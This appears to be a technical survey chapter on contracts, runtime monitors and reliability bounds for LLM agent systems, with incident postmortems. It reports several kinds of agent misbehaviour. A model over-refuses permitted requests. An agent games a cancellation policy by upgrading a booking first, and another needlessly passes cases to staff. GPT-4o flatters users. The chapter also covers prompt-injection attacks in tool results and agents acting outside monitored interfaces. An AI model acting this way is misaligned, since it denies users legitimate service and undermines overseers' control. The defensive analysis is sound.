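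Majority voting can also fail to improve on the best single model when the models differ in quality. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official hazard statements for chemicals from saved web pages. For substances with several statements, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69 and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed once in 70 runs, so it protected the system against the weakest model but was no better than GPT-5-mini alone.

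The program that counts the votes is another component, and the agents cannot make up for its failures. If it fails with probability v and the agents produce a wrong majority with probability w, the system's failure rate is

v + (1 − v) × w.

Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a voting program with a 5 percent failure rate would lose most of its advantage over Gemini. The one failed vote in their test exposed a weakness in the program. A server error had removed one model's answer, and the program then required the two remaining models to agree, so a hazard statement was lost when one of them omitted it. The study covered only nine substances, with ten runs of each, so it supports the advice to compare a vote with the best single model more strongly than it supports any particular failure rate.

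### A floor from joint measurements

The Fréchet lower bound may be zero, and multiplying the parts' success probabilities may give the wrong answer because it assumes independence. Developers can instead measure how often some of the parts succeed together and work out what this implies for the whole chain.

Suppose three parts each succeed in 60 percent of runs. The Fréchet floor for all three succeeding together is zero. Suppose tests also show that each pair succeeds together in 46.5 percent of runs. Then the first part succeeds while the second fails in 60 − 46.5 = 13.5 percent of runs, and the first succeeds while the third fails in another 13.5 percent at most. All three parts therefore succeed in at least 60 − 13.5 − 13.5 = 33 percent of runs, even if the second and third parts never fail together in the runs where the first succeeds.

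With more parts, a computer can do this by linear programming, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value that a set of linear conditions allows. Bhardwaj and colleagues applied it to four copies of one model on 717 tasks:

1. Four agents can succeed or fail in 16 combinations. The program treats the probability of each combination as an unknown, and these probabilities must add up to 1.
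2. Each measured rate is a condition on them. There are four rates for single agents and six for pairs.
3. Because the rates come from a sample, the program lets each one vary within a confidence interval.
4. It then searches for the probabilities that meet all the conditions and make success by all four agents as rare as possible.

The resulting lower bound was 0.2455. Including the four rates at which three agents succeed together raised it to 0.4116, with 95 percent confidence and no assumption about how the failures are related.

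All four agents succeeded on 53.3 percent of the tasks. A direct count of those successes would give a lower limit of about 0.50, which is higher than either floor. Linear programming is therefore for cases where developers have run some parts together but not the complete system. It also becomes impractical for large systems, since each extra part doubles the number of combinations, and twenty parts have more than a million.

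Fitting a model of the correlation may be an easier way to fill the gap, but the result depends on the model's assumptions. A common choice, the one-factor Gaussian copula, assumes that a single hidden influence, such as the difficulty of the task, causes all the correlation. For the three parts above, it predicts that all succeed in 39.2 percent of runs, but the same single and pair rates are also compatible with a system that succeeds in only 33 percent.

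Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated tests of such a system and used the fitted model to calculate a 95 percent lower limit each time. The limit was correct in 36 percent of the simulations with 250 tasks and in only 1 percent with 2,000 tasks, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value, 39.2 percent. When the simulated system had a single hidden influence, the limits were correct about 95 percent of the time. Data on single parts and pairs cannot distinguish the two systems, so a developer would see no warning. Measuring all three parts together would reveal the difference.

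### Inputs that change within the assumption

Every calculation so far assumes that the components' success rates are fixed. But these rates depend on the mix of inputs, as when the refund model's rate depended on the share of orders with several items. Another component can change that mix without breaking any contract.

Consider a search tool that passes documents to a model, the reader, which extracts facts from them. The reader's contract assumes that no document exceeds 100 pages, and the search tool guarantees this. The reader fails on 1 percent of short documents and 20 percent of long ones. During testing, 5 percent of documents were long:

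0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

The search tool's developers then improve it so that it finds more full reports, and half of its results are now long:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%

The failure rate has risen more than fivefold. Every document still has fewer than 100 pages, so the search tool still meets its guarantee and the reader's assumption holds. The new search tool would have passed the rule for comparing contracts, because that rule depends only on which inputs can occur, not on how often they do.

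A similar shift can happen without any update. Suppose a small model answers questions about short documents and passes the rest to the reader. The reader then receives only long documents and fails on 20 percent of them, so the conditional rate can be much worse than the rate from separate tests. Bensalem and colleagues suggest that an earlier stage may also make later ones more reliable by removing bad plans. They describe the direction of the effect as something to measure in each deployment.

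Delahaye and Caillaud saw a version of this problem in 2008 with contracts that include a probability distribution for some inputs. They proved that the success levels of two components can be multiplied if their random inputs are separate. But their rules forbid connecting two components if one produces an input for which the other's contract assumes a distribution. To connect them anyway, designers have to drop the distribution and assume the input can take any value. The component that reads the search tool's documents would then have to succeed on every document the tool might send, which no contract based on a failure rate could guarantee.

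A more practical remedy is to put the mix into the contract. If a fraction s of the documents is long, the reader's failure rate is

1% + 19% × s.

The reader's developers can state separate failure rates for short and long documents, and the search tool's developers can guarantee that at most 10 percent of its results are long. The failure rate is then at most 2.9 percent. Comparing the contracts would also show that the improved search tool breaks this guarantee. If its developers cannot guarantee a limit, the system's designers have to plan for a 20 percent failure rate.

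Tunctürk and colleagues use a similar method when the mix of inputs is uncertain. They estimate a failure rate for each class of input and weight the rates by a range of possible shares. In their chemical example, they first assumed that 20 percent of substances had a single hazard statement, then allowed anything from 5 to 35 percent. This change widened the range of failure rates for the three-model vote from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. The number of tests contributed more to the uncertainty than the mix did, so in that case more testing would have helped more than a better estimate of the mix.

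The classes in their study depend on how many hazard statements a substance has, which is the answer the models are supposed to find, so a running system could not count these classes in its input. The team suggests using a property known in advance, such as the size of the molecule. Document length is convenient because the scaffold can measure it before calling the reader.

The scaffold can also handle documents differently depending on their length. It might split long documents into sections, although the reader could then miss facts that depend on two sections. It might send them to staff, but after the search tool's update that would be half of all documents.

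None of these remedies helps if the classes are wrong. For example, long documents could change from typed reports to scanned pages of the same length, and the 20 percent figure would no longer apply.

### Three layers for three kinds of information

Bensalem and colleagues propose an architecture that assigns each factor of the chain rule to a separate set of checks. In their example, a language model directs a care-home robot. A caregiver asks the robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

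| Layer | When it checks | What it guarantees | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes anything | The plan follows the request, the rules and the user's permissions | It rejects a plan that forgets the water |
| Operational | Once sensor data arrive | The robot acts only in conditions it is certified for | It blocks room 15, where a medical procedure is under way |
| Functional | Continuously during movement | The robot avoids collisions and limits its force | It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor |

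Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If the robot finds rearranged furniture in room 18, the functional layer reports the problem upwards, and the system can make a new plan.

The argument that a single layer cannot be enough rests on when information becomes available. Two runs can have the same request and the same plan, but room 15 is open in one and closed for a procedure in the other. A check based only on the plan must give the same verdict in both, so it either rejects a safe plan or approves an unsafe one. Two other runs can have the same plan and the same starting conditions, but in one a resident walks into the robot's path. A check that finishes before the robot moves cannot distinguish these runs. A check that waits for all the information may come too late, because the robot may already have carried out a plan that nobody was allowed to order.

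Bensalem and colleagues conclude that any adequate design needs at least three stages. One objection is that a single program could check at all three times. They reply that such a program is a three-layer architecture with hidden boundaries, which makes each stage harder to audit. This is a reasonable case for keeping the stages visible, but it makes the claim partly a matter of definition. They have shown that checks are needed at several times, but the number of separate components is still a design choice.

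The layers are also less separate than the argument requires. Whether an action follows the caregiver's wishes can depend on what the robot finds. For example, a resident may be asleep outside the scheduled rest period, and no check of the plan could reveal this before the robot reaches the door. Some questions about the user's intention therefore come up again at later stages.

The number three is less well justified for software agents. The refund assistant's checks, like those for a moving arm, depend on information that arrives in stages. The scaffold can check the customer's identity before the lookup, the chosen item after it, and the payment result after the call. But an agent that makes 50 tool calls gets new information after each one and may need a check every time. Some of its actions, such as saving a draft, are also easy to undo, which weakens the argument for approving everything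 in advance.

The paper contains no experiment, and its numerical example has problems. It gives the three layers success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The Fréchet floor is then 0.77, and the independence product is 0.787. The authors also offer a supposedly tighter lower bound, which adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together:

0.77 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.83

The paper's exact figure for the same assumptions is 0.826, so 0.83 cannot be a lower bound. The formula gives an upper bound because it overcounts runs in which all three layers fail. Adding back the joint failure rates for only two of the three pairs of layers would give a valid lower bound of 0.81. The paper's chain-rule figure of 0.857 is also supposed to be exact, but it differs from 0.826 because the illustrative conditional rates do not fit the assumed joint failure rates. A developer who wants a certified minimum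 should use the Fréchet lower bound or one from linear programming instead.

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Running three checks in sequence takes time, so the design suits agents that plan ahead better than those that must react in milliseconds. A layer can be perfectly safe by blocking every action, and the architecture sets no minimum level of usefulness. The architecture also covers only one agent. If agents exchange messages, one can mislead another without giving any instruction that looks harmful, so the authors suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to an authorized person.

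Correlation could also undermine the layers if the same language model runs several of them. One misleading prompt might then defeat both the check on the plan and the check on the conditions. Using a different model for each layer helps only in part, because models share much of their training data and all the layers examine the same plan. The paper's stronger suggestion is to base the functional layer on a model of the robot's physics that has nothing in common with the language model. In the refund assistant, the scaffold's record of past refunds can play this role. A message that misleads both the model and its judge does not change that record, so the scaffold can still refuse a second refund for the same kettle.

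## Enforcing contracts while the system runs

A runtime monitor is a program that checks assumptions or guarantees while the system operates. Monitoring a guarantee adds little if engineers have already proved that the component keeps it, but nobody can prove this for a language model or a learned camera system. A monitor can stop some of these components' failures before they do harm. It can be small enough for engineers to prove it correct even when they can't prove the component correct, so they can rely on the monitor to limit damage.

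### Runtime assurance in aviation

The standards organization ASTM turned this idea into an aviation standard, F3269. The 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, covers functions that developers have not assured by the usual methods, including ones based on machine learning. The aircraft uses such a function's output as long as a safety monitor detects no problem. If the monitor detects one, a switch transfers control to an assured backup and may return it later. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in their paper *ASTM F3269*, trace the design to papers from 1998 and 2001, one of which described it as using "simplicity to control complexity".

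A person can also perform the unproved function. Some US Air Force F-16s have a system that leaves the pilot in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then flies a recovery maneuver and returns control. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this arrangement the most likely near-term way to certify neural-network controllers, although the F-16 system contains no neural network.

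The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches its safety limit. The drone in the earlier examples must stay within 5 metres of its set height. If it can drift at 1 metre a second, and detection, switching and recovery together take 1.5 seconds, the monitor must act by the time the drone is 3.5 metres off. The height sensor can be wrong by 2 metres, so the monitor has to act when the measured error reaches 1.5 metres. But a drone at the right height can show an error of 2 metres, so the monitor would often switch to the backup unnecessarily. With a sensor accurate to half a metre, the monitor could wait until the measured error reached 3 metres. ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

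The aircraft may operate only where a monitor can detect the problem and a backup can deal with it. If the monitor needs a satellite signal and the backup needs a flat field within reach, the aircraft must stay where both are available. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch and backup also need the same assurance the unproved function would have needed. The arrangement therefore saves work only if these three parts are simpler than that function.

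### A taxiing aircraft and a person detector

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration with simpler monitors. A neural network estimated the position of a runway or taxiway centerline from camera images, and a controller steered by that estimate. The team deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, and then ran it at four in the afternoon.

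Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centerline, one from satellite positioning, one from conventional image processing and one from acceleration measurements. The image-based estimate could correct the satellite-based one, and the acceleration-based monitor started from the better of the two, so the monitors were not fully independent. A separate program predicted where the aircraft would come to a stop and ordered normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. The team used AGREE to check the design's assume-guarantee contracts. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe, and did so again when a network trained on afternoon images ran at noon. The presentation gave these results as videos without failure rates,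 so it shows that the design can work but not how often it would fail.

Cofer also asked whether engineers can always find monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For a network that looks for people on a landing pad, they probably cannot, because a simple program that could reliably tell whether the network had missed someone would make the network unnecessary. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, therefore monitored such a network's inputs. Their monitors checked that the drone carrying the camera was:

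- between 20 and 50 metres above the ground
- flying at no more than 10 metres a second
- holding the camera within 10 degrees of vertical
- inside a set area

Another monitor compared each image's brightness, saturation, contrast and number of edges with those of the training images. A safety switch treated the network's answer as trustworthy only if every check passed.

The team made 12 flights, 11 of them over mannequins, and recorded 6,993 images. Six flights deliberately went outside the permitted height, speed or camera angle, and another was made with adhesive tape over the camera lens. Torens and colleagues conclude that this kind of monitoring can support both performance and safety. In contract terms, however, it checks only the assumption. The network can still miss a person in a clear image taken from 30 metres. Stricter limits on the images should make the remaining answers more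 reliable but leave the pilot without an answer more often.

### How ContrAgent reaches a verdict

An aircraft monitor can often compare a measurement with a limit, but whether an AI agent's tool call is acceptable may depend on what the agent did earlier, such as whether it has already paid a refund. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor for rules that depend on earlier actions. It sits between the model and its tools, and its checks do not use a model.

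Suppose the refund shop lets its model call the payment tool directly, with ContrAgent in between. Preparing the contract takes three steps:

1. The developers choose predicates, which are tests that a program can answer with true or false. Call(refund) is true if the model proposes a refund. Match(amount, price) is true if the amount equals the price that the system stored after looking up the order.
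2. They combine the predicates into formulas of temporal logic, which adds operators such as G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not".
3. Software turns each formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving from one to another.

A language model can draft the formulas from a policy document. ContrAgent translates them back into English so that people can review them.

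| Clause | Formula |
|---|---|
| Assumption: the lookup tool never returns an error | G ¬OutHas(lookup, error) |
| The model looks up an order before any refund | (¬Call(refund) U Call(lookup)) ∨ G ¬Call(refund) |
| Every refund equals the stored price | G (Call(refund) → Match(amount, price)) |
| There is at most one refund | G (Cnt(refund) ≤ 1) |
| The model notifies the customer after a refund | G (Call(refund) → F Call(notify)) |

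The automaton for the lookup rule has three states. It starts in "no lookup yet". A lookup moves it to "refunds allowed", where it stays. A refund before any lookup moves it to "violated", which it can never leave.

For the broken kettle, a conversation could go like this:

| Model's action | Result of the checks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up order 4471 | No rule forbids it | Allowed, and the system stores the price as 2400 cents |
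| Proposes a refund of 24 | The amount differs from the price | Blocked, and the model receives the reason |
| Proposes a refund of 2400 | Every rule on refunds holds | Allowed, and a notice to the customer is now due |
| Proposes another refund of 2400 | This would be the second refund | Blocked |
| Sends the notice | The duty is complete | Allowed |

The payment tool never receives the blocked calls. ContrAgent also removes them from its record. Otherwise, the blocked refund of 24 would count as the first refund, and the corrected refund would break the limit.

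After each event, the contract's value is "fail" if the guarantee is permanently violated and the assumption may still hold, "idle" if the assumption is permanently violated, and "active" otherwise. If the model proposes a second refund, the value is "fail" and the shop should check the model. If the lookup tool returns an error, the value is "idle" and the shop should check the tool. ContrAgent can keep such an error from reaching the model, but it cannot undo anything the tool has already done.

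An idle contract requires nothing more from the model, which could be dangerous if that contract contained the only limit on refunds. Developers should put any limit that must always hold into a separate contract with no assumption. The refund contract in Xiao and colleagues' example has no assumption, requires approval before any refund and sets a limit of $42, so ContrAgent blocks a proposed refund of $50 even after approval.

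### "Always" and "eventually"

A monitor can enforce an "always" rule because a violation happens at a definite moment. If the shop allows one refund, the second refund breaks the rule, and nothing the model does afterwards can undo the violation. The monitor only has to check each call before the tool runs.

The rule about notifying the customer, by contrast, cannot be broken until the session ends. After the refund, the model may look up another order, answer a question or do nothing for an hour, because it can still send the notice later. When the session ends, ContrAgent lists any unfinished duties and asks the model to complete them. If the model does not, the contract fails, but the refund has already gone out, so the monitor can only report the problem.

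Developers can turn such a duty into an "always" rule by giving it a deadline, as users of AGREE do. For example, the rule could require the model's next action after a refund to be sending the notice, and ContrAgent would reject any other action. This may be too strict, since the model might first need to look up the customer's email address. A monitor also cannot make a model act, and the session could crash before the model sends the notice. If the notice is important, the shop can have the scaffold send it.

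Another approach is to intervene before a violation occurs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes an earlier system, ProbGuard, that estimates the risk of a violation from a learned model of the agent and intervenes when that risk passes a threshold. This leaves more time to respond, but it will sometimes stop an agent that would have done nothing wrong.

### Tests of ContrAgent

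Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents must follow written procedures in seven areas of customer service, such as banking and hotels. In some tasks the procedure permits the requested action, and in others it forbids it. They measured success as the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action did not happen. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted 40 tasks in each area.

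| Method | Success | Safety | Median time added per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure and no monitor | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The 32 percent is a weak baseline because that model had not been told the rules. Compared with the model that had the procedure in its prompt, ContrAgent improved safety by only 4 percentage points but success by 26. The prompted model refused many requests that the procedure permitted. Its success rate fell from 87 percent on tasks with one or two rules to 18 percent on tasks with ten or more, while ContrAgent's stayed at 77 percent or above.

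With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety under the prompt fell from 94 to 45 percent. ContrAgent's safety stayed at 98 percent because its verdicts do not depend on the model, but its task success fell from 90 to 68 percent because a monitor can block a weak model's wrong actions but cannot make it complete the task.

The rules came from the benchmark's own procedures, which are unusually explicit. Real policies have gaps and exceptions, so rules for them would be harder to write. A test on recorded runs from 23 models suggests that the library was incomplete even for this benchmark. It raised false alarms in fewer than 1 percent of safe runs for 19 of the models, but it recognized only about 75 percent of the unsafe runs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, it recognized 55 percent of 95 unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules missing from the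 library rather than to errors in evaluating predicates. The 98 percent figure may therefore be too optimistic for other tasks.

Xiao and colleagues also used contracts to grade finished work on τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark that checks only whether the final database is correct. By that check, Claude 3.7 passed all four attempts at 25 to 60 percent of tasks, depending on the area. When the researchers also required it to break none of 37 procedural rules, the figure fell to zero in all three areas.

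Most of the drop came from one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without it, the figures were 59 percent for retail, 26 percent for airlines and 19 percent for telecoms, compared with 60, 36 and 25 percent for correct results alone. The behavior of o4-mini in the telecoms tasks is more worrying. In 46 percent of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes, it acted before looking up the customer's data usage. It might have got the right result only because the data happened to support its guess.

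In a test on GPT-4o, ContrAgent reduced the success rate of attacks hidden in tool results from 47.7 to 11.1 percent, with almost no loss of ordinary tasks. But the team replayed recorded runs and counted an attack as stopped at the first blocked call, although a live agent might have tried something else. The rules also used the benchmark's reference answers to decide which recipients were legitimate, and a deployed system would not have those answers.

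Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software. Results from an independent team with its own policies would be stronger evidence.

### Checking a plan before the first action

A monitor that checks one call at a time can leave an agent unable to finish its task. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a kettle. The agent cancels the original order, which the monitor allows. It then tries to order a replacement, but the monitor blocks that call because the item needs approval, so the customer has neither the original order nor the replacement.

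He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, address this by checking a complete plan before the agent calls any tool. A model writes the plan as a small program with branches, and a conventional verifier checks three things:

- Every tool call meets the tool's precondition.
- The plan cannot get stuck partway.
- Every possible path follows the policy.

In one example, a plan to cancel a flight booking looks up the booking and its age but never checks whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The verifier rejects the plan and reports the missing step, and the model tries again.

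The verifier can also check "eventually" rules, which require an action at some later point, because a finished plan contains the later steps. One rule in the tests requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, and the verifier confirms that every successful path does so. The agent may still depart from its plan, so a runtime monitor checks each call and blocks violations. The agent can then use the plan to find a permitted way to continue.

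He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks. No run with Soteria broke a written rule, while the best existing method avoided violations in at most 93 percent of tasks. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88 percent of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56 percent with the best alternative. The alternatives included the monitor from Bhardwaj's first paper on agent contracts.

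The perfect record is less impressive than it sounds, because He and colleagues scored the runs with the same rules that the monitor enforced and would not have counted a violation that no rule described. They also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

In one unguarded run, an agent upgraded a booking to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The policy did not permit this workaround, but the run still received full credit on the benchmark. A rule that required only a business-class booking at the time of cancellation would also have allowed it.

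The plan probably contributed less than the monitor to avoiding violations. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 74 percent of runs had no violation with an unchecked plan, 80 percent with a plan the verifier had checked, and 100 percent with the monitor added. Soteria's advantage in completed tasks was also less certain for this model. Over five repetitions with fewer attempts at planning, Soteria completed an average of 50.8 percent of tasks and a simpler monitor called AgentSpec completed 48 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals.

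With GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria also raised the cost of each airline task from 3 cents to about 12 cents, because it writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On longer tasks that needed only one plan, Soteria cost less than half as much as unguarded Opus, partly because the agent wasted fewer steps.

### Choosing a response to a violation

| Response | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
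| Block the action | The action is hard to undo | The task may remain unfinished |
| Block it and let the model retry | The model can correct the mistake | More delay, and more chances to find a gap in the rules |
| Switch to a backup | Stopping would also be dangerous | The backup does less and needs its own assurance |
| Ask a person | The decision needs judgment | Waiting and staff time |

An aircraft needs a backup because it cannot stop in the air. Blocking is a good default for the refund assistant, including when the monitor crashes.

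A retry works best if the model receives information about what to change. ContrAgent returns the name of the broken contract, a short explanation and, where possible, the action to take first. Even so, success in SOPBench's healthcare tasks fell from 90 to 83 percent because the agent did not try again after receiving the message. The shop should also limit retries, since a model that can try a hundred variations may find one that the rules don't cover.

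An agent can pass cases to staff too often. In one retail task that He and colleagues describe, unguarded Opus 4.6 made 11 lookups, found everything it needed for an exchange and then transferred the customer to a person. It did this in 23 tasks. If a shop handles 1,000 refunds a day and passes 5 percent of them to staff, who take three minutes over each, staff spend two and a half hours a day on them. If the share is much higher, staff may start approving cases without reading them.

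False alarms matter more in long tasks. If a monitor wrongly blocks 1 percent of calls, independently each time, it interrupts about 40 percent of tasks that need 50 calls:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.40

Checking time is less of a concern when the check uses ordinary code. ContrAgent's checks took about a tenth of a millisecond per call on SOPBench. Soteria's planning took about 0.4 to 2.7 seconds in a typical turn, depending on the model, and a customer might notice that delay.

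### Effects outside the monitored interface

F3269 requires the switch to be the only source of the output that the aircraft uses. If the unproved function had a second connection to the control surfaces, it could keep moving them after the monitor had switched to the backup. Similarly, everything an AI agent does to the outside world has to pass through the monitored interface.

Giving the agent a general tool can easily break this condition. Suppose the refund shop adds a web browser so that the model can read a courier's tracking pages. The browser also lets the model fill in forms on any website. If the monitor blocks a refund, the model might try to help in another way by filing a damage claim with the courier in the shop's name. The refund contract would still hold, since the number of refunds is zero. Even if the browser's actions pass through the monitor, they may appear only as clicks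 and typed text, and none of the refund predicates apply to those.

Tests can break the condition too. If an agent has live internet access during an evaluation, a form it submits reaches a real organization, even though the developer may think of the evaluation as a closed exercise. The people who receive the form are part of the agent's environment, although no contract mentions them. Running the test on copies of websites, or having the network block everything except a few approved pages, is safer than listing forbidden actions, because the list would have to anticipate every such form. Both restrictions make the agent less useful for tasks that need the open web.

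An agent's text can also cause harm. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed in the replayed tests, 82 percent involved no malicious tool call. Some put false information into the agent's answer. ContrAgent can search a reply for set patterns, but it cannot detect, for example, a promise to refund a customer if the wording doesn't match any of them.

The shop should therefore state in its contracts the assumption that every refund goes through the monitored payment tool, and make someone responsible for keeping it true. That person would remove any password that lets the model log in to the payment provider's website. The monitor cannot check the assumption, because it receives only the calls that go through it. But the shop can compare the monitor's log with the provider's list of refunds each night. A refund that appears only on the provider's list went through another route, although by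 then the money has gone. If the model submits a form on someone else's website, the shop has no such list to compare with the log.

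## Renewing contracts when a model, tool or scaffold changes

In ordinary engineering, a contract saves the most work when someone replaces a part. The drone's maker can install a new sensor without rechecking the controller if the sensor's contract refines the old one, meaning that it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Weng and colleagues explain that this works in conventional software because a unit's code fixes its behavior, so other programs can rely on its specification without checking it again.

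When a new language model replaces an old one, the written contract can stay the same, but Bensalem and colleagues note that the probabilities measured for the old model do not carry over. The refund shop's 12 errors in 2,400 cases came from one model with one prompt, and the next model may do better or worse under the same contract.

Even a better measured rate does not make the new model a safe replacement. When one ordinary contract refines another, every failure that the new contract permits was already permitted by the old one. A lower failure rate gives no such assurance, because the new model may fail less often but on different messages. Suppose a judge model reviews the refund model's replies:

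| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Share of wrong replies that the judge misses | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong refunds paid | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The new model meets its contract of 99 correct replies in 100 and makes fewer errors than the old one, yet the shop pays twice as many wrong refunds. The shop had measured the judge on the old model's errors but hadn't written that into any contract.

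A scaffold can also depend on the form of a model's output. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a scaffold that relies on replies in the JSON data format and crashes repeatedly after a model upgrade subtly changes the style of the output. Most of the documented incidents were harder to notice than a crash.

### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a version that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes to training, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. Testing each change separately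 could not show that the model's candor depended on the balance between the signals.

OpenAI recognized the problem by Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's published description of desired behavior already discouraged flattery, but no test before launch measured it. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Another written clause would have added little, as with the units of the Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster data. A flattery test that the model had to pass before launch would probably have caught the change, provided that the test resembled real conversations.

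### Three faults underneath Claude

A model's replies can also get worse when the model itself has not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a drop in the quality of Claude's replies in August and September 2025 to the software and servers that run the model.

On 5 August, about 0.8 percent of requests to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its workload sent more requests to those servers, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users received repeated poor replies. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. A contract for these servers could have assumed that they receive only requests meant for them. Ordinary code can count violations of that assumption,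 so a monitor might have raised an alarm on the first day.

The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and Anthropic removed it after eight days. The third dates back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software that picks each next fragment of text sometimes discarded the most probable one, and added a workaround. In August 2025 they repaired what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper fault. A fast approximate method for finding the most probable fragments sometimes returned completely wrong results.

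Engineers could not have written down a protection they didn't know about, but they could have specified that the most probable fragment must always remain available, and kept testing for this after removing the workaround. Even that test might have missed the fault, which appeared only in some configurations and depended on whether debugging tools were on. Checking a sample of live requests against an exact calculation would have had a better chance of catching it.

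Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Tests of the whole system can therefore miss a faulty component, just as component tests can miss problems in how components interact.

### Changes to the scaffold

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers a second episode, in the spring of 2026. This time the causes were three changes to its coding agent's scaffold and prompt:

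| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less thinking before each answer, by default | 4 March | 7 April |
| Old reasoning deleted when a user returns after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| Limits on reply length, added to the prompt | 16 April | 20 April |

The first change deliberately traded quality for speed, and users disliked it. The second contained a bug. The scaffold should have deleted the model's old reasoning once, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn of the session. As the model continued working, it had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

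The model depended on the scaffold to include its earlier reasoning in each request. A contract could require every request to include all reasoning since the user's return. An ordinary test could then simulate an idle hour, send two messages and inspect the second request. Anthropic's code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests all missed the bug. It occurred only after an idle hour, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most sessions. The contract would have helped mainly by making someone think about idle sessions.

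No contract between components would have exposed the harm from the third change. The new prompt included an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, usually, at most 100 in the final reply. Anthropic found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. It later ran a broader set of evaluations while removing prompt lines one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop. A prompt edit calls for the same measurements as a new model because either can change the success rate.

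Detection can take much longer. In October 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report from the team behind OpenAI's coding agent, found no single large cause for complaints of declining quality. The team had not yet found one cause, a security change that altered the settings that programs started by the agent inherit from the user's computer. Fitch, the developer who traced this fault, dates the first affected release to 1 October 2025 and the bug report to 8 January 2026, more than three months later. A contract requiring the same settings inside and outside the agent would have been easy to test, but the test would have revealed the fault only in the finished release on certain computers.

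*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the coding scaffold Qwen Code with one unchanged model, to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. The success rate on 50 programming tasks ranged from 23 to 39 percent, with no significant trend over time. The use of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. In one release, token use rose by 52 percent while the success rate stayed at 26 percent. Every harmful change that the researchers traced had passed all the project's automated checks.

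The token figures are more convincing than the success rates. Each release had only 100 runs, two for each task, and the two runs had different outcomes on 12 percent of tasks. With that much randomness, two equally good releases could easily differ by 7 percentage points.

### Tools that change under the same name

The refund shop knows when it edits its own prompt, but it may not be told when another company changes a tool. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the Model Context Protocol's public registry of tool servers. Of 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1 percent had changed their description, software package or network address. In 40.6 percent, at least one such change left every identifier the same.

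Many of those changes were probably harmless, because even a reworded description counts as a change. But the registry keeps no versions of the tool definitions, so the census could not count changes in what the tools do.

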